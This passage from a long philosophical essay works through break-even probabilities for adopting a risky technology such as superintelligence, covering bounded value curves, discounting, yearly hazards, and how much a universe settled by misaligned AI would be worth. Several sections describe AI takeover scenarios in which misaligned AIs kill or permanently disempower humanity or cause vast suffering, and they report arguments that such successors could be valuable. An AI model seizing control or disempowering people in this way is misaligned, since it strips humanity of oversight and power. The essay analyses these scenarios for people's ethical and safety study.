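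The aliens also raise the break-even probability p* from 50 to 99 percent, because they leave human expansion with a possible gain of only 0.01, and one system would capture about 1 percent of that. With enough life elsewhere, a bounded curve gives practically the same thresholds as a straight line. MacAskill and Assadi think it absurd that alien civilizations or ancient societies should affect what it is best to do today.

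One response is to apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this violates stochastic dominance. Someone following such a view might reject an option that had at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of total goodness, and a better chance of reaching some. The variety view limits the problem in another way, because distant lives affect the value of ours only if they are similar enough to contribute the same kind of value. It still violates separability, though Forethought describes its violations as tamer than those of other views.

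Another argument against a low ceiling uses a series of trades. Swapping a certain, very good outcome for a 99.9 percent chance of ten times as much welfare and a 0.1 percent chance of nothing looks worthwhile, and so does repeating the trade. But after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²², which almost nobody would accept. Forethought answers that the trades stop being worthwhile once the extra welfare could come only from near-copies of lives that already exist in abundance.

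That answer works for the long chain, but the reachable universe is only 22 tenfold steps away from a single system. Accepting all 22 trades would not be fanatical, since the total risk would be 2.2 percent. Someone with K = 0.01 would accept the first trade but refuse the second, settling for ten flourishing systems rather than a hundred to avoid a 0.1 percent risk. Someone with K = 1 would refuse the fourth. These refusals seem harder to defend than refusing a 99.9 percent chance of extinction.

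### What a gamble can show about K

The obvious way to estimate K is to ask people which gambles they would accept. If p is the highest risk of extinction someone would accept to exchange Common-sense utopia for the best possible future, their K is p/(1 − p). This is their break-even probability written as odds, so using the saturating curve does not derive the threshold from anything more basic. Two people who disagree about the threshold will also disagree about K.

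The curve is still useful for checking whether someone's answers are consistent. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. A person with K = 1 who already had a flourishing Milky Way should refuse to risk more than about two chances in a trillion of losing it to gain all the others. A person who values resources linearly should accept the gamble even if the chance of success were only slightly above one in 20 billion. Most people would probably find both answers uncomfortable and want to revise something.

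Thought experiments of this kind reveal intuitions, but they can't determine K because people might refuse the gamble for different reasons. They might think value has a low ceiling, but they might also dislike risk, object to deliberately gambling with everyone's lives, or be unable to imagine anything better than the utopia described. The 1 percent and 50 percent thresholds in the table therefore follow from particular moral judgments rather than measurements.

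### Modest values and unlimited ones

Bostrom and colleagues call values "resource-satiable" if they can be satisfied with few resources, unlike values for which more resources would always help. They calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5 percent of it could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. A planner who cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor world but would end it in a rich enough one, because the cost of ending it would be trivial. They recommend that after a transition to superintelligence, resource-satiable values should get at least a small share of the resources.

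This would be a good bargain after a successful transition, since people with modest values could have nearly everything they wanted and leave the other galaxies to those who wanted more. But people can't divide the risk beforehand, because either everyone survives or no one does. Somebody with K = 0.01 would want to give up the technology at a 1 percent chance of extinction, while somebody with linear values would want to go ahead even at 99 percent.

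The same conflict can occur within one person. The If Anyone Builds It website's *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives the example of someone who wants enough oxygen to breathe and also wants to keep making the world better. The wish for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but the two wishes together have no limit. If V(x) = x/(x + 0.01) + 0.01x, the unlimited part supplies only 1 percent of the value of the first system. One system still keeps only 10⁻²⁰ of the achievable value, so the threshold is again practically 100 percent. The threshold can be low only if nothing of any importance keeps gaining value as resources grow.

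Averaging the views might seem reasonable to someone unsure which is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this with three versions of utilitarianism: one without limits, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with only a ceiling. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, they suppose that Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 under the first version and 0.8 under the other two. Equal confidence in each version gives an average of 0.53 and so a threshold of 47 percent.

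Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned the news would have had to cut the unlimited view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices about outcomes of a known size. The methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give the unlimited view more influence, which would push the threshold above 47 percent. They don't claim to know which method is right.

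### A ceiling without a floor

The worst outcome considered so far has been an empty universe. The case for a ceiling is much less convincing for suffering, because it seems that making a hell bigger could always make it twice as bad, however bad it already is. *Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates this with Common-sense Infernotopia, a future in which all the solar system's resources support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. MacAskill and Assadi find it at least fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. Suppose this future is on its way, and a technology would either end civilization painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. If the larger hell would be ten times as bad, the technology would be worth using only if the chance of that outcome were below 10 percent.

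If goodness levels off near Common-sense utopia but badness keeps growing in proportion to resources, the worst feasible future is about 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who thinks the chance of such a future is above about 1 in 10²² must then expect humanity's survival to do more harm than good.

How much this depends on the height of the ceiling is easy to check. Let the ceiling be C times as valuable as Common-sense utopia. On the saturating curve C is 1 + K, if Common-sense utopia is what one well-used system amounts to. Suppose that one system of hell is as bad as Common-sense utopia is good, and that expansion leads to a cosmic hell with probability h and to the ceiling otherwise. Its expected value is (1 − h)C − 10²²h, which gives these limits on h:

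| C | h at which expansion is no better than an empty universe | h at which expansion is no better than Common-sense utopia at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10²⁰ | 1% | 1% |
| 10²² | 50% | 50% |

The tolerable chance of hell at first rises in proportion to the ceiling. But anyone who shares the intuition about 99.9 percent odds has a C of 1,000 or less, and nobody could be confident that the chance of a cosmic hell is below 10⁻¹⁹. Even if the hell took up only one of the 20 billion galaxies, the limits in the top rows would still be only a few in a trillion. Raising the ceiling avoids the conclusion only if the ceiling is so high that Common-sense utopia is almost worthless by comparison.

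MacAskill and Assadi note that on this view promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do, and they treat that as a reason to doubt that a ceiling can support maxipok. They don't discuss permanent relinquishment, which would keep most of the achievable good and limit any hell to one star system, but would be better than extinction only if the ban were almost perfectly secure. If the ban had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and expansion then had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a cosmic hell, the expected loss would be 10¹⁰ times the value of Common-sense utopia. A ceiling is supposed to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions, but without a floor, tiny probabilities of disaster still dominate them.

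Adding a floor, a limit on how bad a world can be, restores the balance between good and bad futures. Forethought treats good and bad symmetrically by default, so the worst possible future is about as bad as the best is good, and expansion beats an empty universe whenever the worst future is less likely than the best. But with a floor, making a terrible world much larger hardly counts as making it worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that someone who accepted a floor might add any amount of suffering to such a world for a small amount of happiness, which seems plainly wrong. The Saturation View draft describes its implications for some very bad worlds as "hard to stomach", although MacAskill thinks every view that avoids fanaticism will have similar ones.

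Even with a floor, the result depends heavily on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the curve. Suppose K = 1 and one part in a million of any civilization consists of misery. If we subtract first, the misery makes almost no difference, and p* stays at about 50 percent. If we apply the curve to happiness and misery separately, a single system is still worth about 0.5. But a settled universe contains 10¹⁶ systems' worth of misery, enough to bring the bad side, like the good side, almost to its limit, so S is close to zero. Relinquishment would then be better even if success were certain.

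Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to total the good and the bad separately. In their example, a universe has a million galaxies of good that exactly cancel out a million galaxies of bad. If we subtract the bad from the good first, adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would turn this universe from one no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

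## Arguments about the value of a universe settled by misaligned AI

Most of the thresholds so far set M at zero, which treats every catastrophe as leaving the universe empty. That would be about right for an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. A misaligned AI could also kill everyone, but it might then settle the galaxies, and the value of what it built there could be very positive, zero, or very negative.

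### Extinction and takeover

A single probability of catastrophe combines these two kinds of disaster. Let f be the share of catastrophes in which an AI goes on to settle space, and let A be the average value of what it builds. If the other catastrophes leave nothing, then M = fA and

p* = (S − R)/(S − fA).

Suppose S = 1, R is near 0 and A = −1, so that a universe run by AI is as bad as success is good. The threshold is then 91 percent if a tenth of catastrophes are takeovers, and 53 percent if nine-tenths are. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe and the value of each outcome, but still disagree about using the technology because one worries mainly about bioweapons and the other about AI.

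Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses this distinction to criticize a common argument for delaying AI. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed works well for an asteroid, because an asteroid would leave nobody to settle the stars. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilization, though not a human one. Barnett thinks people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI have confused the end of civilization with its replacement. He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But on the impersonal view, eight billion deaths count for very little beside the 10²³ people who might live around the stars of one supercluster at any given time, so M depends almost entirely on what the AIs do next.

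### Four views of M

The best-known hypothetical misaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, which turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects misaligned AIs to have goals about as alien, which would put M close to zero. On this view, people value many specific things, and a powerful system with other goals would produce hardly any of them except by accident. One of the arguments for Dichotomy, that the best use of resources may be far better than typical uses, also suggests that M is close to zero.

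*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, on whether an unaligned AI might still be morally valuable. Christiano guessed that the AIs' own flourishing would make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align them, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or to above 90 percent. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because it would give people longer to think before they did anything irreversible.

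Barnett goes further and argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a universe settled by aligned AIs to one settled by unaligned AIs, which would put M close to S. At the other extreme, writers such as Brian Tomasik worry about suffering risks, or s-risks, which are possible futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. If misaligned AIs brought about such a future, M would be far below zero.

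With S = 1, the views give very different thresholds:

| M | p* if R is near 0 | p* if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | above 100% | above 100% |
| 0.25 | above 100% | 67% |
| 0 | almost 100% | 50% |
| −1 | 50% | 25% |
| −10 | 9% | 5% |

When R is near zero, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Barnett barely affects the choice between using the technology and never using it, because the threshold is close to 100 percent or higher on either view. The threshold falls well below that only if takeover is worse than an empty universe by an amount comparable to S. Yudkowsky still favours a ban, but if Bostrom is right that he really wants a very long delay, that ban is worth far more than zero. If R is 0.5, the threshold depends heavily on whether M is 0 or 0.9.

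### Whether the AIs would be conscious

On views that value only experience, a universe of machines that felt nothing would be worthless. Barnett doubts that the machines would feel nothing. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information rather than by what the mind is made of. Under global workspace theory, for example, a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and an advanced AI might well do the same. Even a paperclip maximizer could be conscious, and might enjoy making paperclips much as some people enjoy owning a luxury watch.

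A commenter on Barnett's essay explains why many people find this unconvincing. They think of intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals, and of joy, curiosity and consciousness as separate features that humans happen to have or want. On this view, an AI could be intelligent without having those features, no matter how many times consciousness has evolved in animals. The commenter suspects that this view is wrong. It also doesn't fit today's AIs very well, since they acquire many of their abilities from human writing, although an AI might learn to write as people do without feeling anything.

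Consciousness matters less under preference utilitarianism, which values the satisfaction of preferences, and Barnett points out that it might not matter at all. A universe full of unconscious AIs whose preferences were fully satisfied could then be worth as much as success.

Even people who value only experience wouldn't know whether M was positive just from learning that the AIs were conscious. Let c be the chance that the AIs are conscious, and w the value of their universe if they are, so that M = cw. If S = 1, R is near 0 and w = −2, raising c from 10 to 90 percent lowers the threshold from 83 to 36 percent. If w is positive, the threshold is above 100 percent at both values of c.

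There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so nobody can measure c. An AI's behaviour may also be poor evidence, because companies could train AIs to seem sympathetic. Christiano worried about a machine that was better than humans at seeming human, which would make anyone who doubted its feelings look like a monster. He also warned against treating concern for an AI as a reason to let it have its way, since a being that deserves kindness can still want terrible things.

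### What the AIs would want

People who are relaxed about AI successors often think of them as humanity's children. Christiano, in a passage Barnett quotes, replied that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. They might resemble an automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising its profits, rather than producing some strange new kind of art.

Barnett answers that developers train AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having, so he expects misaligned AIs to have preferences similar but not identical to ours. He also thinks AIs would not have to value welfare much to match humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and when people deliberately create conscious animals, they usually do so to eat them. Most would also rather protect a natural habitat than replace it with data centres full of happy AIs, so AIs that cared less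 about nature might produce more welfare.

A selection effect weakens this argument. M is the value of the future given that the technology has already gone badly wrong, so it excludes the AIs that absorbed enough human decency to be safe. Evidence that training on human data makes AIs kinder is a reason to lower p, but it is weaker evidence about the AIs that take over anyway. The same applies to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a reply to the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It treats the success of alignment in current systems as somewhat reassuring, even if their good behaviour comes from a tangle of alien drives. That success is a reason to expect fewer disasters, but we can't infer from it what AIs with such drives would do with the universe if they took over.

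Some misaligned AIs could still be good successors. Christiano counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If S = 1 and extinction has a value of zero, M must be above 0.9 to meet this standard. His example was a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth, reached nearly our level of development and then received control of the real world. Its members would have come from much the same process as we did, so it is hard to justify preferring our values to theirs. But he called this an implausible way to build an AI, so the example suggests only that M could be high for some kinds of misaligned AI, which may not include the kinds companies are likely to make.

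The larger disagreement is about how much good happens by accident. Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Economic efficiency would then largely determine whether the AIs that did the work were conscious, just as it would after a takeover. Suppose that a civilization uses a share a of its resources to create the best things it can, worth 1 per unit, and that every other unit has side effects worth i. Its total value is a + (1 − a)i. If people would devote 10 percent of their resources to doing good and misaligned AIs would devote none, the results with R near 0 are

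| i | S | M | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | above 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | above 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.001 | above 100% |
| −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 9% |

A takeover keeps 91 percent of the value of success in the top row, which is close to Barnett's view, and 1 percent in the third, which is close to Yudkowsky's. Another of Barnett's commenters strongly disagrees with him and expects more of the value to come from people who are trying to produce it. In the bottom row, side effects are slightly bad on average, so deliberate good barely outweighs accidental harm in a human civilization, and nothing offsets that harm after a takeover.

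### Whether people would keep a share

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely outcome of AI takeover in which humanity survives and lives well but permanently loses nearly all of the cosmos. Superintelligent AIs could look after humanity with a trivial fraction of their resources, so they would need to care about people only slightly, and they might pick up that much concern from human training data. The essay's analogy is that people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so were completely safe and took almost no resources. The AIs would also have no use for people, so they would have no reason to mistreat them the way farmers mistreat animals for profit.

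One commenter replies that AIs might not spare humanity even if doing so took very few resources. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose very little energy by leaving a gap to keep Earth lit, since Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. That might be like a couple of dollars to a billionaire, but billionaires don't send everyone a couple of dollars. Another commenter thinks that humanity surviving without real power depends on a fragile balance, because AIs that cared slightly less would let humanity die out, while AIs that cared slightly more would give people some real power. AIs in a hurry might also find it convenient to dismantle the biosphere first. The essay suggests that they could recreate humanity later from genetic data and cultural records, though this wouldn't help anyone alive at the time.

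For people with linear values, takeover could be better than relinquishment if survivors kept even a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. The essay estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable. Survivors who kept one of them would have almost nothing compared with success, but they would still have more than a hundred billion times the resources of a civilization confined to one star system. If the AIs did nothing terrible with the other galaxies, M would be far above R.

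How reliably the AIs would spare humanity matters more for people who think value has a low ceiling. With K = 0.01, one flourishing star system is worth 99 percent of the maximum, and the threshold was 1 percent because we assumed that catastrophe left nothing of value. If every takeover instead left people flourishing around one star, M would equal R and the threshold would be 100 percent. But if only half of takeovers did, the threshold would be 2 percent, and if nine in ten did, it would be about 9 percent. Someone with these values would need to be almost certain that the AIs would leave people flourishing before accepting a large risk of takeover.

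Forethought describes a deal that could satisfy both groups, in which nearby space is governed by current human values and distant regions go to whatever is most valuable. This would be sensible for a voluntary handover, but an AI that had already seized control would have much less reason to agree to it.

### Suffering as a side effect

A misaligned AI could cause enormous suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it helps control behaviour. An AI that needed vast numbers of robots or smaller programs to work for it might make them capable of suffering for the same reason, and it might lack the sympathy that evolution gave humans. How common such suffering would be depends partly on how complex a mind must be to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create huge numbers of them without noticing that they do.

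Research could also cause suffering. Suppose an AI simulated 500 million years of animal evolution, down to the nervous systems, to learn what kinds of intelligent life tend to evolve, and each simulation took 10⁴⁸ operations. On Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer powered by one star, each simulation would take about 12 days. If simulated animals can suffer, each one might contain as much pain as the whole history of animal life on Earth. The AI might get equally good answers from a simulation that used less computation and left out most of the animals, but it would have no moral reason to choose one.

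A commenter on Barnett's essay offers one reason for hope, which is that a mind that can foresee the consequences of its actions might not need anything as crude as pain. People working hard towards a goal mostly try to avoid pain. But the commenter also thinks fear and stress could still be useful to intelligent minds, and expects AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. Whether M is positive might therefore depend on the quality of their working lives. M would also be lower if the AIs harmed any other civilizations within reach.

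### How good human settlement would be

A universe settled by people could contain terrible suffering too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, start by adding up the welfare of beings on Earth today and extrapolating it into space. They think the average human life is probably good and the average life on a factory farm probably bad. Wild animals are harder to judge, but most are small and die soon after birth, and there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every person.

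The total therefore depends on how much the small animals count. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, a future in space is good on balance if each animal's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. Under the square-root rule, a brain with a million times as many neurons counts only a thousand times as much, so the suffering of wild animals outweighs the happiness of people. Nobody knows whether either rule is right.

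Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more optimistic argument is that future agents who can shape the world as they like should create more good than bad. Such agents will probably care about the things we would value after careful thought, or about things to which we are indifferent, because it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we find terrible. The argument is less reassuring about misaligned AI, because an AI that is indifferent to suffering can still cause a great deal of it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect most of the bad in the future to come from worlds controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

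Critics doubt that the argument is strong enough even for humans. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce cruelty would not have foreseen the rise of factory farming, and people may find digital minds even stranger than farm animals. A good future might also require many things to go right at once, whereas intense pain is bad on its own. If so, most futures well short of the ideal could contain little of value and plenty of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate of whether people would relieve more suffering in space than they caused. They assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as much on aims we would endorse as on aims we would find terrible. One critic thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result.

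Some of these critics also reject the idea that happiness can always make up for suffering. If it can, then a world where huge numbers of people live in agony could be better than one where everyone is very happy, as long as the first world also had enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who rejects it might put S below zero even if nearly everyone in a settled universe were happy. But the critics may also have to defend the awkward claim that an empty universe is better than a nearly perfect one. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* and an essay from the Sentience Institute also question whether human survival has a high expected value.

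Aligning AI with human wishes could create another moral problem. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs whose interests matter, it will be extremely hard to avoid both making dangerous AIs and mistreating safe ones. S could be low or even negative if obedient AIs did all the work and were conscious and miserable, even though that future might look like a success to the people in charge.

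Brauner and Grosse-Holz give people who are pessimistic about human settlement of space a reason to prevent human extinction. If humanity dies out, aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, and they might do worse. This doesn't help the case for a risky technology, because giving it up would keep people alive and prevent the AI. Someone who thinks that human settlement would be bad on balance, and that people would stay on Earth without the technology, should reject the technology at any probability of catastrophe.

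It isn't clear that AIs would cause more suffering than people would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that settlement by an uncontrolled AI might be worse than human settlement. Some people who give priority to suffering tentatively expect the AI to cause slightly less suffering, since humans might take wild animals with them and would want to fill space with life. Nobody has seen either kind of settlement, and I don't expect either side to persuade the other soon.

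A commenter on Barnett's essay suggests that S should exceed M because success keeps more options open. If people in control of aligned AIs discovered that some alien set of values was better, they could still adopt it. Barnett replies that this argument already favours human values, because it relies on humans choosing well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give such options little weight, because in the worst futures the agents in control would choose badly.

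### How the worst cases affect the threshold

No observation yet determines M, so anyone who uses the formula has to average over guesses. Suppose that S = 1, that R is near 0, and that catastrophe has a 60 percent chance of leaving nothing of value, a 30 percent chance of leading to an AI civilization worth 0.3, and a 10 percent chance of leading to a universe with more suffering than happiness. If that last universe is worth −1, M is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, and the threshold is about 99 percent. If it is worth −10, M is −0.91, and the threshold is about 52 percent.

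These figures assume that human settlement would be worth 1. If it would be worth only 0.1 on the same scale, perhaps because people would waste most of their resources, the thresholds are much lower in the bad cases:

| Value of the worst case | M | p* if S = 1 | p* if S = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.01 | 99% | 91% |
| −10 | −0.91 | 52% | 10% |
| −100 | −9.91 | 9% | 1% |

The worst case lowers M by its probability multiplied by how bad it is, so a 1 percent chance of −10 lowers M as much as a 10 percent chance of −1. Someone who gave extra moral weight to suffering would use larger negative numbers, as would someone who thought the same resources could produce more pain than pleasure.

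It might therefore be worth trying to make takeovers less terrible as well as less likely. If S = 1, the worst case is worth −10, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, then halving the chance that a catastrophe leads to the worst case, from 10 to 5 percent, raises the expected value of using the technology by 0.1. Reducing the chance of catastrophe from 20 to about 15 percent would raise it by the same amount.

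## Models of one-time risk and yearly risk

Success and relinquishment are both worth more if civilization lasts longer, so their values, S and R, depend on how much danger remains after people choose whether to give up the technology. A transition risk is a one-time chance of catastrophe from introducing a technology. A standing hazard is a yearly chance of catastrophe that continues as long as some condition lasts. Superintelligence might carry a large transition risk, since the first such system could be misaligned, but a safe one might reduce the standing hazard by helping people stop pandemics, deflect asteroids and prevent wars. Giving up superintelligence would avoid the transition risk but leave the standing hazard in place.

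Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show why stopping has opposite effects on one-time risk and yearly risk. If each dangerous technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of ending civilization, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the odds of surviving them all, but never running them avoids the risk. But a civilization that stays forever at a constant yearly risk will almost certainly die out eventually. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century kept repeating, one repeat would presumably end in catastrophe.

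### How long civilization would last

If the standing hazard is a constant h per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). The expected length of the future is the area under this curve, 1/h years. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected future of 1,000 years, although 63 percent of civilizations facing that risk would die out sooner.

The same calculation works in centuries. If the risk per century is r, the expected number of centuries that civilization completes is (1 − r)/r. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) gives the example of a 1 percent risk per century, which makes the expected future 99 centuries long. The first 69 centuries account for half of that total. Unless the risk is extremely low, most of the expected future lies within thousands or perhaps millions of years, and hardly any lies billions of years away.

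### The threshold with yearly risk

Suppose that a year of civilization is worth v₀ without the technology and v₁ with it, that the standing hazards are h₀ and h₁, and that catastrophe leaves nothing. Let ρ be the rate of pure time discounting, which means giving later welfare less weight only because it is later. A year that lies t years ahead then counts for e^(−ρt) of its full value, and civilization survives to see it with probability e^(−ht). Multiplying these and adding up all future years gives

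R = v₀/(ρ + h₀) and S = v₁/(ρ + h₁).

Since M = 0, the break-even probability is 1 − R/S, or

p* = 1 − (v₀/v₁)(ρ + h₁)/(ρ + h₀).

Bostrom's person-affecting threshold has the same form, with ρ = 0 and people's yearly chance of dying in place of the extinction hazards.

A technology might make life safer but no better, so that v₀ = v₁, and lower the yearly risk of extinction from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 10 million. If we don't discount, giving up the technology is worth 87,000 years and success is worth 10 million, so p* = 1 − 87,000/10,000,000, or about 99 percent.

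With ρ = 1 percent, the threshold drops to about 0.1 percent. Relinquishment is worth 99.89 years at full value and success is worth 100.00, so the millions of extra years add only about six weeks. Most of the gain in safety goes to people tens of thousands of years from now, whose welfare is discounted to almost nothing, whereas a catastrophe would destroy the next century, which contains most of the discounted value.

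Both hazards are illustrative. If h₀ were 1 in 870,000, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite as an upper estimate of the natural hazard, the thresholds would be 91 percent and 0.01 percent. But h₀ also has to include human-made dangers that would remain without the technology. If these posed a 20 percent risk per century, the threshold would be 18 percent even with ρ = 1 percent, because the extra safety would help people soon enough to matter.

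### How discounting and better lives interact

The formula contains ρ and h only as a sum. Discounting at 1 percent a year therefore has the same effect on p* as a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction that no technology could remove. At that discount rate, half the value of a steady future falls within the next 69 years.

This makes immediate improvements in people's lives much more important than safety. In the table, the hazards stay at 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 10 million, and any improvement in the value of a year starts at once.

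| ρ per year | v₁ = v₀ | v₁ = 2v₀ | v₁ = 10v₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 53% | 77% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 51% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |

When ρ is much larger than both hazards, p* is close to 1 − v₀/v₁. A technology that immediately doubled the value of every year would then justify a risk of about 50 percent, even to someone who cared very little about the distant future. Discounting therefore favours caution about technologies whose main benefit is long-term safety, but it can favour large gambles on quick benefits.

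The threshold stays high only if the benefits come quickly. If ρ is 1 percent and the technology makes each year ten times as valuable, but only after 100 years, the threshold is 77 percent instead of 90. A delay of 500 years reduces it to 6 percent, and a delay of 1,000 years to less than 0.2 percent. With the same ρ, a year about 5,000 years away would have to be worth 10²² times as much as this one to count equally. Cosmic settlement takes much longer than that, since even light takes 2.5 million years to reach us from the Andromeda galaxy.

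Anyone who discounts at 1 percent a year can therefore ignore nearly everything that makes the stakes cosmic. But they must also accept that one death today is as bad as about 485 million deaths in 2,000 years. Many philosophers doubt that the date of a benefit could matter this much in itself, as David Thorstad notes while making a different argument. He distinguishes pure time preference from discounting for the chance that future benefits never arrive. The formula already covers part of that chance with h, the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. Economists often discount the future by several percent a year, but some of that may reflect uncertainty about survival, so using the whole rate as ρ could count the same risk twice.

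### If the danger continues

A threshold of 99 percent for a technology that only adds safety requires that success make civilization over 100 times safer. Thorstad examines what happens if danger stays high. He builds on a model that Ord presented in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and Sittler (called Adamczewski in later papers) developed further.

In the Ord–Adamczewski model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. That is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20 percent and 999 if r is 0.1 percent. Removing all of this century's risk, without affecting any later century, has a probability r of preventing extinction, and the future it would save is worth v/r, including the present century. The expected gain is therefore v, whatever the risk was, because a higher risk makes the removal more likely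 to save civilization but makes the future it saves worth proportionally less.

Thorstad (2023) concludes in *High risk, low reward* that believing in high existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. Pessimism weakens the case even more if each century is more valuable than the last. When the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 percent.

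His reasoning about reducing risk also applies to taking a new one. A technology with a 10 percent transition risk would remove about 100 centuries of expected value in a world with a 0.1 percent risk per century, but less than half a century in a world with a 20 percent risk. People who expect civilization to end soon anyway have less to lose by adopting the technology, but they also have less to gain if it leaves the hazard high, because they would have little time to enjoy its benefits.

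If the technology leaves the hazard unchanged and its benefits are immediate, these two effects cancel. Without discounting, p* is then 1 − v₀/v₁ at any level of hazard. The effects don't cancel for the cosmic prize, because it takes a long time to collect. At a hazard of 20 percent per century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about one in five billion, and the chance of surviving long enough to reach Andromeda is about one in 10^2,400. That leaves whatever people could build around nearby stars in the first few thousand years, which might still be a great deal if they expanded fast enough.

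A technology could also increase the yearly risk. Cheap tools for engineering viruses might cause no disaster when they first appeared but make every later year more dangerous. If h₁ is ten times h₀, ρ is zero and the technology makes each year less than ten times as valuable, then giving it up is better even if the transition risk is zero. The calculation for superintelligence therefore requires a forecast of the yearly risk after it is introduced, as well as the risk from introducing it.

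### Whether the danger will pass

Someone who expects high risk this century can still expect a long future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilizations might go through a "time of perils", when they had the power to destroy themselves but had not yet learned to control it. In Thorstad's version of this idea, the risk is r per century for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level r_l. The value of the future is

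[1 − (1 − r)^N]V(r) + (1 − r)^N V(r_l),

where V(r) is the value of a civilization that faces the risk r forever.

The length of the dangerous period makes an enormous difference. Suppose that using a technology successfully leads to N centuries with a 20 percent risk each, followed by a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million. Giving it up keeps the yearly risk at 1 in 87,000, as before. With no discounting and equally good lives in every century, the thresholds for the initial transition risk are

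| Dangerous centuries after success | p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 22 or more | No acceptable risk |

Thorstad compares a short time of perils to a weekend when you have a 20 percent chance of dying each day, followed by a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted a year, you would almost certainly die anyway, and you might do better to enjoy the time you had.

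The table assumes that giving up the technology keeps people out of the dangerous period. If people without the technology would still face a 20 percent risk per century forever, perhaps because of engineered pandemics, R is worth only four centuries. The threshold is then above 99 percent even if the technology takes 20 centuries to end the danger, but it falls to 26 percent if the technology takes 50. A time of perils is therefore a reason to use the technology only if the technology is a better way to end the danger than the alternatives.

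Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass, one of which is that humanity will become wiser. He grants that nations might unite and give more weight to everybody's safety. But India and China each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so uniting would make existential safety less than seven times as important to either of them as it is now. He thinks even a twentyfold increase would fall far short of what pessimists need. Political reforms could also make governments more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they were.

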